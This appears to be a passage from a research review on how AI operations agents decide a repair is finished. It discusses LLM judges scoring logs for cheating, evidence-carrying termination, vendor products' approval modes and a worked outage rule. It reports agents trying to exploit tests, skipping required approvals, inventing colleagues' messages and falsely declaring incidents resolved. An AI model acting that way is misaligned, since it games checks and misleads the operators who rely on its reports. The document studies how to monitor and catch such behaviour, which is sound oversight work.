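However, giving a judge a known answer may not be enough to make it reliable. Advani's judges did poorly even when given the task's specification. They had to give a single verdict on a long log, whereas SREGym's judge is a newer model and answers narrow questions about a short text. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

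### Judges that disagree about where to draw the line

Judging is harder when there is no agreed answer. Fu and colleagues asked four models to read the logs of their runs and score the evidence that the agent had tried to cheat the test. A score of at least 0.3 counted as suspicious, and a score of at least 0.85 counted as an exploit. Claude Opus 5 rated 15 percent of runs as suspicious or as exploits, while GPT-6 Astra rated 68 percent that way.

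The table compares some of these pairs with the graders in SREGym. The column for chance is calculated from the published figures.

| Graders | Same verdict | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnoses in SREGym** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human expert | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 and human expert | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| **Suspicious behaviour in Incident-Arena** | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 63% | 0.67 |
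| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 71% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 38% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 37% | 0.12 |

The two Claude models agreed on 89 percent of runs, a higher rate than GPT-5.4 and the expert had in SREGym. The Claude models' kappa is lower, though, because both called most runs honest and so would often have agreed by chance.

The lowest kappa values understate how much the judges agreed. Opus 5.5 called 80 percent of runs honest and Astra only 32 percent, so they could have agreed on at most 52 percent of runs, and they agreed on 51 percent. The rank correlation between their scores, which is 1 if two judges put all runs in the same order, was 0.85, the highest of any pair. They largely agreed on which runs were more suspicious but used different thresholds for calling a run honest.

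A team could correct a judge's threshold by testing it on runs that people have classified. Without such runs, the figures can't establish which judge is right, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Their main results on cheating used GPT-6 Astra as the judge and would be very different with Opus 5.

Judges can also refuse to score a run. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 696 of the 3,000 runs, and the comparison covers only the 2,272 that all four judges scored. An operations team would need a rule for handling runs that its judge does not score.

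### What a judge can add to a check of live state

A judge, like any check added to a set that must all pass, can reduce false acceptances but may also reject good repairs. A weak judge catches too few bad repairs to justify that risk. In the earlier invented example, an agent repairs the service in one attempt out of five, and the check wrongly rejects 5 percent of good repairs and wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad ones. Of 100 attempts, 19 good repairs and 4 bad ones pass the check. If the best judge in Advani's study then reviewed those 23, with the same error rates as on tau2-bench, it would reject about 1.4 of the good repairs and 0.5 of the bad ones. The share of accepted repairs that are good would rise only from 82.6 to 83.5 percent.

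Judges are more useful for checking things that are recorded in the log but don't show in the state of the system. For example, a service may be healthy even though the agent skipped a required approval or invented a message from a colleague. According to Advani, Cao and colleagues (2026) found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the tau-bench runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. They used a model as the judge for part of the work, so their figures depend on its accuracy.

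A judge can also compare the agent's report with the log to check whether the agent ran the tests it mentions and whether it ran them after its last change. These questions are narrow, and the log contains the answers. A simple program could answer some of them by comparing timestamps, and a stopping rule could then reject any claim that the task is finished if it lacks recent evidence.

A judge can also usefully look for evidence that the agent saw and dismissed. In one SREGym problem, a component crashed because somebody had changed the database's password. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had also seen that a network connection to the database succeeded while the application's database connection failed, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still concluded that memory was the cause. Clark and colleagues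 did not test whether a second model would have noticed the contradiction, but all the evidence for it was in the log.

If a judge finds such a contradiction, the next step is to check it with a test of the system, such as trying to log in to the database. The result of that test determines whether the repair worked.

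## What stopping rules can an agent use on a production system?

A production system has no reference repair to compare with and no hidden final check. Unless a person reviews the result, the last check is the one the agent or its controller runs before stopping.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that no such check can be complete in an open, changing world, because two gaps remain. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a check assumes and the real ones. The paper covers agents that produce code, but both gaps affect repairs too. If nobody wrote down that the hotel's old bookings must survive, a check can pass even if a repair loses them. A repair that passes a check at three in the morning may still fail at the midday peak.

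They recommend using evidence from the running system to keep revising the requirements and checks. People should keep authority over consequential decisions but can delegate routine ones. A stopping rule for production therefore needs to cover both the evidence the agent needs before stopping and what happens after it stops.

### Making the agent cite its evidence

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a rule called evidence-carrying termination, under which an agent can't finish a task just by announcing that it is done. It works as follows:

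1. Before the run, somebody writes a contract that lists every claim the agent must support, the calculations it may use, and the items and dates the evidence must cover. The agent can't change the contract.
2. During the run, a program records each tool call as a receipt. The receipt identifies the call, shows whether it succeeded and what it covered, and includes a digital fingerprint of the response, so that later alterations are detectable.
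3. To stop, the agent submits a certificate. For each claim, it gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that links them.
4. A verifier, which is ordinary code and not a language model, confirms that no claim is missing and that every cited receipt exists, succeeded and covers the right items and dates. It then repeats each calculation.
5. If everything matches, the verifier returns "complete". If anything fails, including the verifier itself, the result is "continue", with codes for the reasons.

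In the port incident, for example, a contract could require the agent to send at least 120 test posts after its last change and report the share that failed. The agent would report a share of zero and cite the call that sent the posts. The verifier would confirm that the call came after the last change and recompute the share as 0/120. If the agent had run the test before its last change, it would have to test again.

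Liu tried the rule on questions about generated data, such as finding the largest values or comparing two periods. The main analysis covers 22 tasks. Each task ran three times with all the necessary evidence at the start and three times with something missing or wrong, which gives 66 runs of each kind. The comparison controller had looser rules for accepting a completion and allowed one recovery attempt. In another version, a language model read the full log and decided whether the agent could stop. The middle column below is calculated from the published totals.

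| Stopping rule | Stopped too early, incomplete start | Finished with support, incomplete start | Continued needlessly, complete start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 40 of 66 | 26 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Model that reads the full log | 18 of 66 | 19 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 31 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The zero premature stops are unsurprising, because the verifier tests for the same kind of support that the trial counts. The more informative result is that the strict rule did not prevent agents from finishing. In the 66 runs from incomplete starts, the controller always stopped, and 40 of those stops were wrong. With evidence-carrying termination, 31 runs stopped correctly and the other 35 did not reach a supported answer within the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls, so on a production system someone would have to handle them.

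When the task was already complete at the start of a run, the rule never made an agent continue needlessly, whereas the model that read the log did so in about a third of runs. On average, evidence-carrying termination took 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.34 more seconds per run than the controller.

The trial was small and artificial, with simulated tools, one model setup and 24 tasks. Liu left two of the tasks out of the main analysis because they tested whether the evidence could be trusted. Even if the 66 runs were independent, zero premature stops would rule out only a rate above about 4.4 percent.

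Moving the rule to operations would also require changes that Liu did not test. Receipts would need an expiry time, because measurements of a live service go out of date, unlike answers about a fixed set of data. Any change the agent makes should also cancel earlier receipts. The contract would have to describe a healthy service instead of a particular repair, because nobody knows the fault in advance. Liu acknowledges that a contract can omit a requirement and that the program recording the evidence can be wrong. The verifier checks only that the log supports the claim, so in either case it could accept a claim that the service works when it does not.

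### What to tell the agent when a check fails

When a check rejects an agent's answer, the agent needs to know what to do next. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested how much the check should tell it. The agents used tools to gather figures and then stated a total. One check recomputed the total from the results the agent had received, and another tested whether the agent had made every required tool call.

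Dubey took 55 runs that these checks had flagged and that really were wrong. A program returned each conversation to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with different instructions. The success rates are shares of these 55 runs, averaged over three repeats:

- 45 percent recovered when the agent learned which check had failed, but no values.
- 36 percent recovered after a general request to check again.
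- 36 percent recovered when the agent also received the details of the finding.
- 28 percent recovered when the agent was told to use its calculator.
- 16 percent recovered when the agent simply tried again without new instructions.

After Dubey corrected for making five comparisons, naming the check was the only method that clearly beat trying again. The study did not test naming the check directly against the general request. The difference between 45 and 36 percent is about five runs, which is weak evidence that naming the check is better. Giving more detail did not seem to help, although 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total.

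The experiment rolled back only the conversation. An operations agent would also have to undo its changes to the system, as Stratus does in its undo-and-retry loop. Dubey's agents could often correct a total using figures they already had, but an operations agent usually needs new measurements.

The name of the failed check shows an agent which symptom it must remove, as does the list of failures that Stratus passes on. Naming the check is therefore safer when a separate check tests for the obvious shortcuts.

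Retrying doesn't fix some failures. When a tool was broken, Dubey's agents kept fetching the same broken result. A limit on repetition ended these loops after 10 steps instead of 30 and passed the problem on. A stopping rule for a production system needs a similar limit and someone to receive the problem.

### What deployed products do after a repair

Makers of commercial operations agents describe a check after each repair, but they document the permissions an agent needs to act in more detail than the evidence that a system has recovered. The descriptions below are the makers' own claims, except where an outside engineer tested the product.

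Microsoft says the last step in its Azure SRE Agent's work is to verify that the fix worked. In Review mode, a person approves each change, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts immediately. The agent refuses to delete resources in either mode. Microsoft also claims that the product has "clear escalation paths".

In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an alert at 3:47 a.m. that a program's memory use has reached 94 percent after climbing since 1:30. The agent recalls that a restart resolved a similar incident before. After approval, it restarts the program, measures memory use at 42 percent and declares the incident resolved.

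That measurement doesn't show that the fault is gone. The restart may be only a stopgap, and the earlier incident suggests that the problem recurs. Several readings over the next half hour could show whether memory use is climbing again. A more accurate status would be "service restored, cause unknown".

Datadog sells a monitoring system and an agent that works with it. According to Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, a user can click "Verify Resolution" after a repair. In its example, the issue is shown as resolved because its monitor has returned to normal. If the user clicks too soon, the status may be "Not resolved yet" because errors from before the repair are still in the monitor's measurement window. Datadog advises waiting for the monitor to recover and then checking again. Waiting prevents this kind of false rejection, but the result still depends on what the monitor covers.

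Datadog's agent can also page engineers and open incidents. It normally needs approval to change infrastructure, but a preview version can act without it when an administrator's rules allow both the action and its target.

AWS claims its DevOps Agent produces plans with steps to resolve an incident, check that the fix worked and revert a change if necessary. Users can also pass an investigation to support engineers, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026) reports that the agent has been able to make changes itself since August 25, 2026. Every change needs an operator's approval, and the agent refuses deletions even with approval.

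Takayama tested the agent on two network failures. In one, the agent proposed a new firewall rule but could not add it, because the product did not support that action. In the other, it added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered. An agent can find a plausible repair that it can't make, which is another reason to give it a way to hand over unfinished work.

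The result of an action still needs to be checked even if a person approved the action. A person who approves a restart decides whether it is acceptable before anyone can know whether it will work. If the product then reports "resolved" after one reading, the person may go back to sleep. Some products also reduce the role of approval. Microsoft said in an October 2025 update that by default its agent never changed Azure resources without a person's consent. Two months later, *Fix It Before They Feel It* (saziz_msft, 2025), a post on the company's blog, advertised a demonstration with "Zero human intervention required".

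Neither Microsoft's nor Datadog's page on repairs gives an error rate for the verification step. The false success rates measured in Incident-Arena and AppWorld come from test environments, so they don't show how often a deployed product wrongly closes a live incident.

### Incidents that overlap

An agent on permanent duty has no single finishing point. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for this situation. Each run introduces about 60 faults over an hour, then adds none for half an hour. The environment removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and about six are active at a time on average. Every two minutes, the agent starts afresh with the alert history and its own saved notes, and has 110 seconds to act.

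Overlapping faults make alerts hard to interpret. Depending on the application, 39 to 76 percent of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. An alert may therefore stay on after a good repair or clear after a useless one, depending on whether the other faults persist.

Tian and colleagues score three stages in order: linking a fault to an incident, locating the cause, and repairing the fault while it is still active. A repair normally counts only if the check for that fault's symptoms returns to healthy and stays healthy until the environment removes the fault. Each stage is worth a third of the score, so an agent that repaired nothing could still get 66.7 out of 100. The highest score was 41.3. The table shows five of the tested combinations, with user impact as a percentage of the degraded requests that occurred when nobody intervened.

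| Method and model | Faults linked to an incident | Causes located | Faults repaired | Degraded requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 151% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 81% | 14.3 |

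No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of faults, partly because of the test's schedule. In one successful case, Keep-agent reversed a faulty deployment three minutes after the fault began, and the service took up to five more minutes to recover. A four-minute fault would have ended before the service recovered. In another case, Claude Code needed three attempts before it chose the right repair, and it did so two minutes before the environment removed the fault. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load heavier than in a typical hour of production. With five faults per run, one of their agents handled 16.7 percent of faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

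The number of repairs is also a poor guide to what users experienced. Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna repaired nothing by this definition, yet its users had fewer degraded requests than when nobody intervened. Its actions may have helped temporarily, or the difference may be chance, since each row averages only three runs. RAG, which makes a single plan each time it starts, left users considerably worse off with Kimi K2.5.

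The methods also differ in when they close an incident. Runbook, a fixed set of rules, marks an incident as resolved the next time it starts if its command succeeded. It does not check the service, so it loses track of a failed repair, and another alert from the same component opens a new incident. Keep-agent keeps each incident open for the whole run, so a second fault in the same component is added to the first fault's incident and can go unnoticed.

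Each incident needs its own stopping rule, tied to the component that the incident affects. The agent's turn can end while an incident is still under observation, as long as another program keeps monitoring it and can start the agent again.

### A worked rule for a queue outage

The earlier service receives 100 jobs per second, can process 120, and needs ten minutes to clear the 12,000 left by a two-minute outage. Suppose the jobs are orders at an online shop, handled by twelve worker programs that each process up to 10 per second. A wrong setting stopped all the workers, and an agent has just corrected it.

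All the numbers in this rule are invented, but readers can adapt the reasoning behind them to other services. A separate program runs the rule and takes the measurements. The agent can propose that an incident is over, but it can't close it.

| When | What must be true | If it is not true |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the repair | The stored setting is correct | The agent corrects it |
| After 2 minutes | The queue has shrunk by at least 1,200 orders | The agent gets one more attempt |
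| Within 20 minutes | The backlog is gone | The program calls a person |
| During the next 10 minutes | Orders wait less than 10 seconds, at most 0.1 percent fail, and all test orders reach the database | The program repeats the watch once, then calls a person |
| At the end of the watch | Every order from the outage is accounted for exactly once | The program calls a person |
| During the next 24 hours | No order waits more than 30 seconds | The incident reopens |

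The rule doesn't require the alert to clear at once, because even a good repair can't make that happen. One of SRE-Marathon's alerts fires when more than 1,000 messages have been waiting in one part of a queue for two minutes. If the shop's queue had only one part, that alert would stay on for about nine minutes after the repair.

The two-minute test instead checks whether the queue is shrinking by at least 10 orders per second, half the predicted rate. At that speed, the backlog would clear in 20 minutes, which is the deadline. While the queue is shrinking fast enough, the agent is not allowed to change anything else. This prevents it from mistaking a slow recovery for a failed repair and changing a setting that was already correct.

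If the queue isn't shrinking and the workers are still processing no orders, the agent undoes its change and tries another repair. If the queue isn't shrinking but the workers are processing 100 orders per second, the repair worked but there is no spare capacity, so undoing it would stop the shop again. The agent should keep the repair and add workers, within a limit set in advance. Two more workers would restore spare capacity of 20 orders per second.

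When a queue is long, Runbook sets the number of workers to two, whatever caused the delay. In this outage, the workers would read the same wrong setting and process nothing, but Runbook would still mark the incident as resolved two minutes later.

Once the backlog is gone, the program restarts one worker to confirm that the setting survives a restart. Capacity briefly falls to 110 orders per second, which is still enough. Restarting a worker earlier would have halved the spare capacity while customers were waiting.

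The ten-minute watch then covers about 60,000 real orders, enough to measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. The program also sends a test order every 10 seconds and looks it up in the database. Sixty successful test orders would rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent, but the lookups can reveal orders that the shop confirms but doesn't store. If a measurement is missing, the condition fails.

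The final condition catches shortcuts and lasting damage, such as a deleted queue or duplicate orders. The program confirms that each order number accepted during the outage appears exactly once, either in the database or on a list of orders set aside for a person.

If all goes well, the agent's work ends about 20 minutes after the repair, although customers have had normal service for half of that time. The incident is then marked "under observation" for 24 hours to cover the next daily peak. If 115 orders per second arrive at midday, the workers have little spare capacity, and a slightly slower database could make the queue grow again.

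During this period, the rule uses a more sensitive limit than the ordinary alert. If the workers stopped again, the alert would fire after about 130 seconds, with 13,000 orders waiting. A 30-second limit on the age of the oldest order would reopen the incident when about 3,000 were waiting. The incident also reopens if the setting changes back or if measurements stop for more than a minute. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving each alert a predefined response. Here, the response is to restart the agent with the incident's full history, including the number of attempts so far, so that a relapse doesn't give it new retries.

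The program calls a person if any of the following happens:

- Two repair attempts have failed.
- The backlog is still there after twice the predicted time.
- Orders are missing or duplicated.
- Measurements are missing, so nobody can tell whether the service works.
- The repair needs an action that the agent may not take.
- The incident reopens after the agent has already repaired it once.

The limit of two attempts is strict because the backlog grows with each failed repair. If a wrong repair takes two minutes to reject, another 12,000 orders join the queue, which doubles the backlog and raises the predicted clearing time from 10 to 20 minutes. The program has to recalculate the deadline after each attempt, or it would reject a good second repair for being slow.

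The person should receive the current measurements, the changes the agent made and the name of the condition that failed. For missing or duplicated orders, they also need the order numbers. An agent could resend the missing orders automatically, but some customers may have bought the item elsewhere by then, so the shop has to decide whether to deliver or refund.
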